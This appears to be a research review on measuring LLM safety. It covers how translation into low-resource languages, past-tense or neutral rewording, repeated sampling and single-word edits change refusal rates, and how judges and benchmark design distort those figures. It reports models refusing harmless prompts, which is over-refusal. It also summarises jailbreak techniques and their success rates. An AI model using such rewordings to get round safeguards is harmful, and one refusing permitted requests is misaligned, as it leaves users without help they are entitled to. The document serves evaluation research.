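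*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language gave each reply separate scores for harm, helpfulness and whether the model had understood the request. The models refused up to 69% of the requests in English but as few as 0% in Yoruba, and the researchers attribute this largely to poor comprehension. One model, Aya 101, showed understanding in only 28% of its Yoruba replies, even though its developers had included African languages in its training.

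Most of the models gave harmful answers more often in the Nigerian languages than in English. The largest gap was 23 percentage points, for GPT-4o Mini in Yoruba. A model can hardly give relevant harmful help with a request it hasn't understood, so poor comprehension wasn't the whole explanation, and the increase points to weaker safety training. The gap may understate this weakness, because the requests that GPT-4o Mini failed to understand couldn't produce harmful answers.

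Counts of missing refusals can overstate how often attacks succeed. Ifebi and colleagues found that three small models refused far less often in low-resource languages. They discarded replies that were very short or in the wrong language, but counted every other reply that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. A fluent Yoruba paragraph on an unrelated subject would therefore have counted as a safety failure.

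Aziz and colleagues report refusal rates that have the same weakness, but they also offer two pieces of evidence that the models understood at least something of the requests. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they were treating harmful and harmless requests differently. The researchers also found information about harm inside the models even where refusals failed.

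With commercial models, the remaining effect of language may be mostly on the quality of the replies. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent seven such models requests translated into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). Language clearly affected how often the replies were nonsensical or irrelevant, but its effect on harmful answers wasn't statistically significant. The study used only 47 requests, and every model did best in English, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

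Nonsensical replies can also make a model look less safe than it is. Vij and colleagues counted a reply as acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant, and they saw more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Reviewers could mark some unusual replies as not applicable, but Vij and colleagues suggest that future tests use separate labels for gibberish and off-topic replies. Without such labels, a safety score partly measures language ability.

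### Translating only part of a request

Translating a whole request changes the language of the harmful content and of everything around it. Three of the researchers from the five-version experiment later tried to separate these two changes. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) divided each request into an instruction to the assistant, such as "Write a guide", and an activity, such as "picking locks". They wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish, giving nine combinations, and left the connecting words in English.

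The most informative comparison is between translating only the instruction and translating only the activity. Both versions use the same two languages, and each has one part translated. The table gives the harmful-answer rates for 190 requests.

| Instruction | Activity | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4-mini | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
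| Spanish | English | 3.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 11.6% |
| English | Spanish | 9.6% | 10.0% | 0.5% | 22.6% |
| Chinese | English | 5.3% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| English | Chinese | 9.1% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 19.5% |
| Spanish | Spanish | 10.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 11.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 23.7% |

For Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral, translating the activity into Spanish led to roughly two or more times as many harmful answers as translating the instruction. The pattern for Chinese was weaker and less consistent. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the requests in every combination.

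The evidence is weaker for refusals, which the researchers had chosen as their main measure. Gemini refused about 5 percentage points less often when the activity was in Spanish than when the instruction was, and the difference was about the same for Chinese. DeepSeek showed the same difference in Spanish and almost none in Chinese. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Mistral's difference in Spanish was 13.7 points and remained significant, but the researchers added that model after seeing the first results.

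If English words for harmful activities help to trigger refusals, translating those words should matter more than translating "Write a guide", and the results tend to support this. But the activity was also usually longer than the instruction, averaging 14 characters in Chinese compared with 5, so translating it changed more of the request. The models also didn't depend on English words alone, since Gemini still refused 85% of the requests when the instruction was in Spanish and the activity in Chinese.

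The mixed version in the five-version experiment had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave harmful answers to 15.1% of the requests with or without it. That version translated noun phrases wherever they occurred, so it often left part of the harmful activity in English. The two experiments also used different judges, different limits on reply length and partly different requests, so the choice of what to translate may not explain why their results differ. Even so, "mixed Chinese and English" is too loose a description of a test to predict its result.

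Mixed-language sentences can be hard to follow, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether Gemini could interpret them. They separately asked it to identify the instruction and the activity in each prompt without carrying out the request, and it got both right for 70% of the prompts. They then repeated the main comparison using only requests for which it had done so in both versions. The difference in refusals was 4.6 percentage points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, close to the 5.3 points they had originally found for both languages. Misunderstanding therefore probably doesn't explain why translating the activity mattered more, at least for Gemini.

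This check left only about 130 requests per language, presumably the easiest to understand. A model may also read a sentence more carefully when asked to analyse it than when asked to reply to it. The researchers also ran the nine combinations on 50 harmless prompts to see whether the effect was specific to harmful requests, but the estimates ranged from −8 to +6 points and none was distinguishable from zero.

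## How attempts, judges and changed meaning affect the measured fall

Three of the rewording experiments tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and got very different results. Andriushchenko and Flammarion put requests into the past tense, Golchin and Wetter used neutral words and invented settings, and *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* relied mostly on translation software. The table gives GPT-4o's harmful-answer rates.

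| Rewording | Original wording | One rewording | Several tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 1% | 57% | 88% (any of 20 rewordings) |
| Neutral words and invented setting, AdvBench | 0% | 81% | 93% (up to three rewordings) |
| Paraphrase, Chinese, mixed or indirect question | 5% | 4–7% | 12% (any of five versions, including the original) |

The experiments used different requests and sometimes different releases of GPT-4o. They also differed in how many attempts each request got, who judged the replies, and how closely the reworded requests kept their original meaning.

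### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request with probability p each time someone sends it. The chance of a safe reply is then 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, the chance that all k replies are safe is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose rewording has no effect, and a model has a 5% chance of answering any request harmfully on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one harmful answer is then 5% for one attempt and 64% for 20. A researcher who uses this measure, sending each original once and each request in 20 rewordings, will report a rise of 59 percentage points that comes entirely from the extra attempts.

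Published comparisons have given one attack more attempts than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack had 392 replies per request to choose from, and the rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies vary widely. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on the same model, under a different judge. Some of the 160 prompts were hardly harmful (one asks for tips on adult dating apps), so the 83% is a poor measure of danger, but it shows how much repetition alone can raise a success rate.

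In the past-tense experiment, one rewording succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. With p = 0.57 and k = 20, the formula predicts a harmful answer to practically every request, since 0.43^20 is about 0.00000005. The observed figure was 88%. The prediction fails because it gives all 100 requests the same p. If request i has its own probability pᵢ, the expected rate is

(1/N) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

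and this can never exceed the formula's result for the average p. In the extreme case, a model that always answered 57 of the requests and never answered the other 43 would stay at 57% however often anyone tried. GPT-4o was somewhere in between.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the spread of these probabilities with a Beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that have not produced a harmful answer after k attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α), much more slowly than under the simple formula. A curve with α ≈ 0.44 and β ≈ 0.33 reproduces both the 57% and the 88%. Because both parameters are below 1, most requests have a probability close to 0 or close to 1. Two figures are too few to test the curve, but it also gives about 84% after ten attempts, which fits Andriushchenko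 and Flammarion's remark that the rates often began to level off around that point.

An attacker who needs only one good answer cares about the best of k attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as a success only if all k attempts work, so the expected rate is the average of pᵢ^k. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o would give harmful answers all 20 times for about 22% of the requests. The same behaviour could appear as 22%, 57% or 88%, depending on how successes are counted.

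If the original requests had also had 20 attempts, an average success rate of 1% per attempt would have produced harmful answers to at most 18% of them, leaving GPT-4o with a rise of at least 70 points. But the 1% comes from a single harmful answer among 100 requests. The true rate could be as high as 5%, in which case the originals might have reached 64%. Comparing the results after one attempt, 1% for the original requests and 57% for the reworded ones, avoids this problem.

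Extra attempts add little if the replies hardly vary. The five-version experiment ran at a temperature of zero, and repeating the original wording produced no new failures. Its researchers expect more failures at ordinary settings, so its 12% is probably a low estimate. But extra attempts can't explain most of the disagreement between the experiments, because the rates after a single rewording already range from 4% to 81%.

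### The judge's share of the result

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had three judges label the past-tense replies. The table gives the harmful-answer rates before and after rewording.

| Model | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B | Set phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% → 88% | 1% → 65% | 13% → 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% → 83% | 1% → 66% | 34% → 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% → 53% | 0% → 25% | 8% → 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% → 98% | 21% → 56% | 34% → 79% |

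The rise appears under every judge, but its size varies. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it is 53 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 25 with Llama-3. The models' safety ranking also depends on the judge. R2D2 is the least safe of the four models with GPT-4 as the judge, but safer than both OpenAI models with Llama-3.

The judges' instructions probably account for much of this. GPT-4 rated replies from 1 to 10, considering clarity, detail and accuracy. Llama-3 was told to label a reply unsafe only if it clearly gave specific details that the original request asked for, so a general history lesson should count as safe. The third judge was a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. It labelled 34% of GPT-4o mini's replies to the original requests as harmful, compared with 1% for the other two judges, presumably because it missed refusals that used other phrases. That raised the starting point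 and made the effect of rewording look smaller.

In 2024, Souly and colleagues compared such judges with five paid labellers, whose ratings of 1,361 replies to attacks they converted to a 0-to-1 scale. On average, searching for refusal phrases overstated the labellers' ratings by 0.48, and asking a language model whether the reply was a refusal overstated them by 0.35. GPT-4, following Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 1-to-10 instructions, overstated them by 0.15. OpenAI's moderation filter understated them by 0.16, while the HarmBench classifier and Souly and colleagues' own judges were within about 0.02. The direction of GPT-4's error suggests that GPT-4o's 88% is too high, but the labelled replies came from other attacks, so the 88% can't be corrected by subtracting 15 points.

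Souly and colleagues, who had earlier failed to reproduce Yong and colleagues' 43% result for Scots Gaelic, traced the overstatement to attacks that also make a model's answers worse. They sent the same altered requests to Dolphin, a model without safety training to make it refuse. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to get the worst answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions altered in the same ways. A judge that checks only for refusals counts a poor answer to a harmful request as a success. However, many of the attacks used codes or odd formats, and a plain question about the past probably does less damage to the answer.

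Better judges have replaced most of these methods, but the wording of their instructions still affects the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected one reply from each of six models to each of the 400 HarmBench text requests. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled the same replies under 12 sets of instructions that all defined harm the same way. DeepSeek V3's harmful-answer rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions. Small changes of phrasing made more difference than whether the instructions asked the judge to check each claim separately or give an overall verdict. For DeepSeek V3, three sets with the same structure and type of framing produced rates that differed by up to 20 percentage points.

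A swing of 24 points is as large as many of the effects in rewording experiments. But most of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, where the rate moved by 40 points, presumably because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a song is harmful. In every other category it moved by at most 5.4 points, and GPT-4.1's rate moved by only two points in all. Golchin and Wetter used the 200 HarmBench requests that don't involve copyright, so their results should be much more stable than DeepSeek's range suggests. Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions were right.

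A judge can be inaccurate and still give a fair comparison if it makes the same errors on both sides. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = t · a + f · (1 − a)

where a is the true harmful-answer rate, t is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful, and f is the share of safe replies that it wrongly labels harmful. If t and f stay the same for both wordings, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

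measured rise = (t − f) · true rise

If a judge labels 90% of harmful answers as harmful (t = 0.9) and 10% of harmless ones as harmful (f = 0.1), a true rise of 50 points would appear as 40. A judge with the same error rates for both wordings therefore makes the effect of rewording look smaller. A judge can exaggerate the effect only if its error rates depend on the wording, which is quite likely because a flat refusal is easier to label than a vague answer about an invented world. If f were 2% for the original requests and 20% for the reworded ones, a model that never gave a harmful answer would show a rise of 18 points. Golchin and Wetter's check against human experts suggests that such errors explain only a small part of the rise they found.

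Repeated attempts magnify judging errors. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 unaltered requests 100 times each. Three automatic judges put the share of requests with at least one harmful answer at 100%, 80% and 50%, while manual inspection found about 42%. If a judge mislabels 1% of safe answers and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one of the 100 answers as harmful for 63% of the requests that had no harmful answers.

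### Requests that no longer ask for the same thing

Rewording "Write a guide to picking a lock" could produce the milder "Why are some locks easier to pick than others?" or the vaguer "How do people get past locks?" Whether such changes distort a result depends on which rate the researchers report.

In the five-version experiment, for example, translating requests into Chinese cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals from 71.4% to 58.6%, but its harmful answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. The table converts these rates into counts, assuming that no reply was both a refusal and harmful.

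| Version (370 requests) | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 264 | 55 | 51 |
| Chinese | 217 | 29 | 124 |

The original score was inflated by 12.8 points when measured by refusals, but the model was 7.1 points safer in Chinese when measured by harmful answers. The number of replies that were neither refusals nor harmful more than doubled.

Lost meaning explains only part of this. The researchers' judge rated 94% of the Chinese versions as keeping the original aim, so about 23 requests had lost it, but the "neither" group grew by 73. The rest must come from how Gemini replied. It may have given general information, misread some requests, or reached the 256-token limit before getting to anything dangerous. Gemini showed the same pattern with mixed-language requests and indirect questions. GPT-4o-mini did not. Its refusals in Chinese fell from 89.2% to 80.8%,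 and its harmful answers rose. A fall in refusals can therefore come with more danger in one model and less in another.

Researchers have three main ways to check that a reworded request keeps its aim. One is to have people read the original and reworded requests side by side, preferably without the model's reply, since an alarming reply could persuade them that the request had been harmful all along. This is slow, and people may disagree about what an indirect request is meant to obtain, as Golchin and Wetter's experts sometimes disagreed about whether a reply was safe.

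A language model can do the same job cheaply. In the five-version experiment, Claude rated all 1,480 reworded requests, but it also judged the replies, and the researchers warn that this is circular. If Claude overlooked an implied aim, it might mark the request as changed and the reply as harmless, and both mistakes would make rewording look less dangerous. Its ratings are still useful for checking particular explanations. For example, Claude judged that only 82.4% of the indirect questions had kept their aim, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful-answer rate across all the indirect questions was 7.3%. If the questions that lost their aim produced no harmful answers, the rate on the rest was 7.3% / 0.824, or 8.9%. That is still well below the 14.9% for the original wording, so lost aims can't explain the whole drop.

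The third option is to judge the reply against the original request and ignore the reworded one, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did, and as Golchin and Wetter did. If the judge is strict, bad rewordings then lower the harmful-answer rate rather than raise it. But they can still lower the refusal rate, because a model that answers a milder question hasn't refused. The method also can't show whether a safe reply came from a careful model or a careless rewording. Separate ratings of the reworded requests would show which.

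The original requests also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. If the original request is acceptable, a model that answers a reworded version with the same aim has not shown a safety failure.

None of these problems seems large enough to explain the gap between 81% and 4–7% in GPT-4o's results after one rewording. Rewordings that lost the original aim should have lowered Golchin and Wetter's figure, provided their judge applied that aim properly. More likely, their rewordings hid the explicit purpose of a request, which translation and paraphrase usually leave in place.

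### A worked comparison

Suppose researchers have 200 requests about locks, with no near-duplicates, and one reworded version of each. They send each original and each reworded version once, at the same settings. One judge labels all 400 replies against the original requests, following fixed instructions and without knowing which version each reply came from. The results below are invented.

| | Reworded: harmful | Reworded: safe | Total |
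|---|---|---|---|
| **Original: harmful** | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| **Original: safe** | 34 | 150 | 184 |
| **Total** | 46 | 154 | 200 |

The harmful-answer rate is 8% in the original wording and 23% after rewording. Only the requests whose result changed affect the difference. Let b be the number that became harmful (34), c the number that became safe (4), and N the number of requests (200). Then

difference = (b − c) / N = 15 percentage points

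standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N = 2.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 to 21 points. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated samples would give a wider interval, about 8 to 22 points, because it would ignore that each request serves as its own comparison.

Next, two people who haven't seen the replies compare each reworded request with its original and decide that 20 no longer have the same aim. Six of those 20 had become harmful and one had become safe. Among the remaining 180 requests, the rates are 8.3% and 22.2%, a difference of 13.9 points with an interval of about 8 to 20 points. The researchers should report both results, since the two people may have been too strict or too lenient.

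They then repeat the experiment with five attempts at each version of all 200 requests, and count a request if any of its five replies is harmful. The rates rise to 13% for the original wording and 37% for the reworded requests, a difference of 24 points. Comparing the 37% from five attempts with the 8% from one attempt at the original wording would give a difference of 29 points.

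## Tests that separate harmful content from alarming words

Most rewordings hide both the alarming words and the signs of a harmful purpose, so losing either could explain a fall in refusals. Researchers have therefore looked for requests that have one without the other, such as harmless requests that sound dangerous, and have changed single words while keeping the rest of the request the same. In the small open models they have tested most closely, wording clearly affects refusals, but harm seems to affect them more.

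### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

*XSTest* (2023) contains 250 harmless prompts of ten types and 200 harmful ones for contrast. In "How do I kill a Python process?", for example, "kill" means stopping a computer program. Other harmless prompts use figures of speech or ask about fictional people, and one asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. Because some of the harmful prompts use the same alarming words, a model can't do well on both parts just by looking for words like "kill".

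Early models did badly on the harmless prompts. Bocconi University reports that Llama 2 refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%, mostly because of figurative language and words with two meanings. *XSTest* attributes such mistakes to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to certain safety-related words and phrases.

People wrote the XSTest prompts by hand, whereas *OR-Bench* (2024) used an automated pipeline to produce 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are meant to be harmless. Most tests use a hard subset of 1,319, often called OR-Bench-Hard. The benchmark also includes about 600 toxic prompts, so that a model can't score well just by answering everything. Its chart shows the refusal rate for seemingly toxic prompts on the horizontal axis and for truly toxic prompts on the vertical axis. An ideal model would be in the top left corner, because it would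 refuse every truly toxic prompt and answer all the others.

OR-Bench counts a refusal as a mistake whenever the model could have given a safe and helpful answer. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Most people would want a model to answer, but a thief could use the same information. A model might refuse because the request contains the word "shoplifting" or because it misjudges the risk, so over-refusal isn't always a reaction to words.

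### Results on recent models

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* includes a large check of public test sets from August 2026, in which six commercial models responded to each prompt once. The table gives refusal rates for two harmless sets and for the harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

| Model | XSTest, harmless | OR-Bench-Hard, harmless | StrongREJECT, harmful |
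|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 94.9% |

These models refused between one and seven of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, so the test is nearly saturated and can barely distinguish among them. XSTest has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models on its prompts or similar ones. The low refusal rates show that these models handle this kind of question well, but they don't show that alarming words no longer affect their responses in general.

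OR-Bench-Hard still separates the models, with refusal rates from about 6% to 33%. Some of those refusals may be defensible. The small open model Qwen3.5-4B refuses about 89% of the set, nearly 1,200 prompts, but Zhang and colleagues used only 476 of them when they wanted refused prompts that were clearly harmless. *Health-ORSC-Bench*, a newer set of health questions, reports that models tuned for safety often refuse up to 80% of its hardest harmless prompts.

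The table leaves out requests that a provider's separate filter stopped. For Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard, nearly three times the share that the model refused. It also blocked 16.3% of StrongREJECT, which brings the total share of harmful requests refused or blocked to about 97%. A test that counts blocks and refusals together appears to measure the model but mostly measures how the filter reacts to wording.

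### A test with all four combinations

Neither benchmark covers harmful requests in plain language. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the independent researcher Alex Kwon tested harmful and harmless prompts in both alarming and plain wording, with 120 prompts in each of the four groups. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and were divided by whether they contained words from a list of alarming terms. The harmless prompts with alarming wording came from XSTest, and the plain ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Kwon preregistered the test, fixing the word list and the labels before seeing any results.

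Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of the harmful requests, with or without listed words. It refused 59% of the alarming harmless prompts and 8% of the plain harmless ones. A model that reacted only to the listed words would have refused few of the harmful requests without them, so Qwen2.5-1.5B must have reacted to something else as well.

The results don't show that alarming words had no effect on harmful requests. If a model already refuses every plainly worded harmful request, alarming words can't add any refusals. This ceiling effect also undermines Kwon's regression, which gave a coefficient of 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for alarming words. When a model refuses every harmful request, the best-fitting coefficient for harm is infinite, because a larger value always fits slightly better. The value of 5.12 must therefore depend partly on how the fitting program limits large values.

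Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2, a small model with weaker safety training, to avoid the ceiling effect. It refused 66% of the harmful requests with listed words, 59% of those without, and 12% of the alarming but harmless prompts. The coefficients were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for wording. Kwon calls the seven-point difference between the two harmful groups a real but small effect of the words. With 120 requests in each group, however, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −5 to +19 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

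Another weakness of the comparison between the harmful groups is that they contain different AdvBench requests, which may also differ in topic. Kwon describes the comparison as stripping out alarming words, but nobody edited the requests. Requests without a listed word can still state their harm openly, as "commit insider trading" does, so the group without listed words is only a partial test of harmful requests in plain language. Karne's experiment used indirect requests that hid the aim much more thoroughly, and the model complied with them far more often.

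The harmless groups differ in source as well as in wording. Kwon acknowledges that some of the gap between 59% and 8% may reflect other differences between XSTest and Alpaca, and treats the gap as an upper limit on the effect of alarming words. The estimate for harm has the same problem, because all the harmful requests are from AdvBench and none of the harmless ones are. A model that had learned to refuse AdvBench's style of command would seem to be responding to harm. Ruling this out would require harmful and harmless requests by the same writers, in the same sentence forms.

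### Adding one alarming word

Zhang and colleagues avoided differences between prompt sets by comparing each prompt with an edited copy. They tested eight open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In one experiment they added a single alarming word unrelated to the request, as in "How do I pick a lock? Bomb". They drew the words from a list of 99 that covers the topics in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

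The comparison across models used 130 requests from a harmful set that every model had nonetheless answered at least some of the time. Adding a word at the end of a request raised refusals in all eight models, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In the largest Qwen model, the refusal rate rose from 22% to about 71%. Words in the middle of a request had less effect, raising refusals by 0 to 21 points.

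Zhang and colleagues tested whether the extra word raised refusals only when Qwen3.5-4B couldn't identify it as out of place. In a separate chat, they asked the model to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. On the requests where it could do so reliably, the word still raised refusals by 19 to 33 points, depending on its position.

But a model that can spot the stray word when asked may still treat it as part of the request when it replies. In another experiment, the researchers added ten words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The refusal rate rose by 37 percentage points, and in 98.6% of the refusals the model discussed the added word as part of what the user wanted. This result is harder to interpret because the model misread the request but may have been refusing what it thought the user had asked for. A person who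 got such a message might also wonder what the sender meant.

Adding words that name a literary or playful style lowered refusals of harmful requests by about 19 points on average and refusals of harmless ones by 30. None of the groups of words suggesting an educational, professional or fictional purpose lowered refusals, though the researchers had guessed they would. A stated purpose seems more relevant than a writing style to whether a request is acceptable, so this is a stronger sign that refusals depend on surface features.

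### Replacing one word

Replacing a word with a synonym is a cleaner test because it can leave the request intact. Zhang and colleagues took OR-Bench-Hard prompts that a model had refused, found the word that contributed most to the refusal, and replaced it with a synonym without harmful associations. This cut refusals by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. As a control, they replaced a word that had little influence on the refusal, and refusals changed by at most 2 points. The control matters because only refused prompts were chosen, and the models would probably have answered some of them on a second try anyway.

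They repeated the test on harmful requests, using the toxic prompts from OR-Bench. The substitution lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, but they could apply it to only 64% of the prompts. For another quarter, no word kept the meaning without also naming the harm. The harmfulness of the replies rose by at most 4 points, so many of the prompts that were no longer refused still didn't get dangerous answers.

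Zhang and colleagues also had two models that hadn't written the synonyms judge whether each edit preserved the meaning of the request. The stricter model accepted 61% of the changes to harmless prompts and 58% of those to harmful ones. It accepted more than 80% of the control changes, so replacing an influential word was more likely to alter the request. The table shows the effects for the edits that both models accepted.

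| Prompts | Fall in refusals, all edits | Fall in refusals, accepted edits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (OR-Bench-Hard) | 3 to 28 points | 2 to 16 points |
| Harmful (OR-Bench toxic set) | 8 to 23 points | 1 to 10 points |

Part of the original effect therefore came from changes in meaning. The remaining effect is still a problem for benchmarks, since one synonym could move a score by several points. For harmful requests, however, it is far smaller than the effect Golchin and Wetter found after changing the whole request. The experiment replaced only one word, so replacing several might have a larger effect.

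Deleting a phrase such as "without getting caught" had a larger effect than substituting most synonyms. It cut refusals of harmless prompts by 4 to 50 points, although the result for Llama was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But the two checking models judged that at most 13% of these deletions left the request unchanged, so a large fall in refusals may be appropriate.

### Isolating the effect of a word inside the model

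To find out how the words affect refusals, Zhang and colleagues measured the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it began its reply. That state depends on the whole prompt, so a single measurement can't show what one word contributed. They therefore used a crossed design, combining each of 96 prompts with each of 24 pairs of words. A pair consisted of an alarming word and a neutral one of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For prompt p and word pair w, they calculated

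D(p, w) = state with the alarming word − state with the neutral word

Both versions contain the same prompt and an irrelevant extra word, so subtracting one from the other removes what they have in common. The difference can then be split into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the average change that alarming words cause, A(p) is the part specific to the prompt, B(w) is the part specific to the word pair, and I(p, w) is the part specific to their combination. Because the test combines every prompt with every word pair, the prompt and word effects average out and leave μ. In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared part, μ, accounted for 30% of the squared size of the differences, twice as much as the part specific to each word pair.

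Different alarming words mostly shift the model's internal state in the same direction. To check that this direction wasn't specific to the chosen examples, the researchers estimated it from some of the prompts and words and tested it on others. The alarming word shifted the state in the expected direction in 95% of the new combinations, and larger shifts tended to go with larger increases in refusals.

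Such a correlation could still arise if the words affected the internal state and the refusals separately, so the researchers changed the state directly and left the text alone. Pushing the state back along the direction undid 41% to 92% of the extra refusals caused by an added word, depending on the model. Pushing it forward on prompts with no added word raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points. Pushes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect. The internal change is therefore part of how alarming words cause refusals in these models.

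However, the direction also distinguished harmful from harmless XSTest prompts that share the word "kill", ranking the harmful one higher at least 94% of the time, so it isn't simply detecting the word. By the time the model starts its reply, the word's effect on the model already reflects the rest of the sentence. These experiments used only small and medium-sized models and English prompts, so the effect sizes may not carry over to commercial models.

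### How harmless phrases become triggers

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether safety training creates this sensitivity. Xue and colleagues did, for a broader group of phrases, in a March 2026 experiment. They studied what they call refusal triggers, the harmless remnants of harmful training requests. One began as a request about burgling an office. With the harmful parts removed, it asked how to get documents from a filing cabinet "legally and securely", and the model learned to refuse it.

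They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmless versions in three steps, each further from the original wording. The last version of the office example only asks how to obtain documents safely from an office and doesn't mention a filing cabinet. The table gives the refusal rates for the version of Llama 3 described earlier.

| Harmless question | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and ordinary examples |
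|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful parts removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 71% |
| Looser paraphrase | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64% |
| General topic only | 2.0% | 96% | 45% |

The refusals spread well beyond the exact words in the training set but became less common with distance from those words, at least when the training included ordinary examples. A general increase in refusals can't explain that pattern by itself. In a second experiment, on Llama 2, the harmless prompts that the model refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal state than the harmless prompts it answered.

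Adding ordinary instructions to the training data did little to solve the problem. With about 22,000 Alpaca examples added, the Llama 3 model still refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. When Xue and colleagues instead used 248 harmless examples built from the triggers, it refused only 1% of them. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell from almost 100% to 59%. However, harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

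These triggers make it harder to divide prompts into alarming and plain. No list of dangerous words would include "filing cabinet", but a model can learn to refuse requests that mention one, so a prompt that looks plain to a researcher may contain a trigger the model picked up in training. Such triggers could also raise refusals of harmful requests, and the benchmark score would then overstate how well the model recognizes harm.

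### Telling requests apart and being willing to refuse

A model can raise its score on harmful requests by getting better at telling them from harmless ones, or just by refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, has a separate measure for each. The first is discriminability:

d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on harmless requests)

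The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. If a model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, d′ is 0. The second measure is the response criterion, which describes the model's bias towards or against refusing:

c = −½ · [z(refusal rate on harmful requests) + z(refusal rate on harmless requests)]

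The formulas assume that the model refuses a request when the evidence of harm passes a threshold. They also assume that this evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for harmful requests and one for harmless requests. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

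In Kwon's test, SmolLM2 refused 66% of the alarming harmful requests and 12% of the alarming harmless ones. Since z(0.66) is 0.41 and z(0.12) is −1.17, d′ is 0.41 + 1.17, or about 1.6. A model that reacted only to alarming language would score 0, because all these prompts contain it. Comparing plain harmful requests with alarming harmless ones is a harder test, because only the harmless requests sound alarming. SmolLM2 still scores about 1.4, whereas a model that reacted only to the listed words would have a negative score.

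Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 120 harmful requests. Because z(1) is infinite, calculating its d′ requires a correction, and the usual one adds half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. This makes the refusal rate 99.6% and gives a d′ of about 2.4 for alarming prompts. The same rates on 1,200 prompts would have given about 3.1, so a d′ based on a perfect score depends heavily on the number of prompts.

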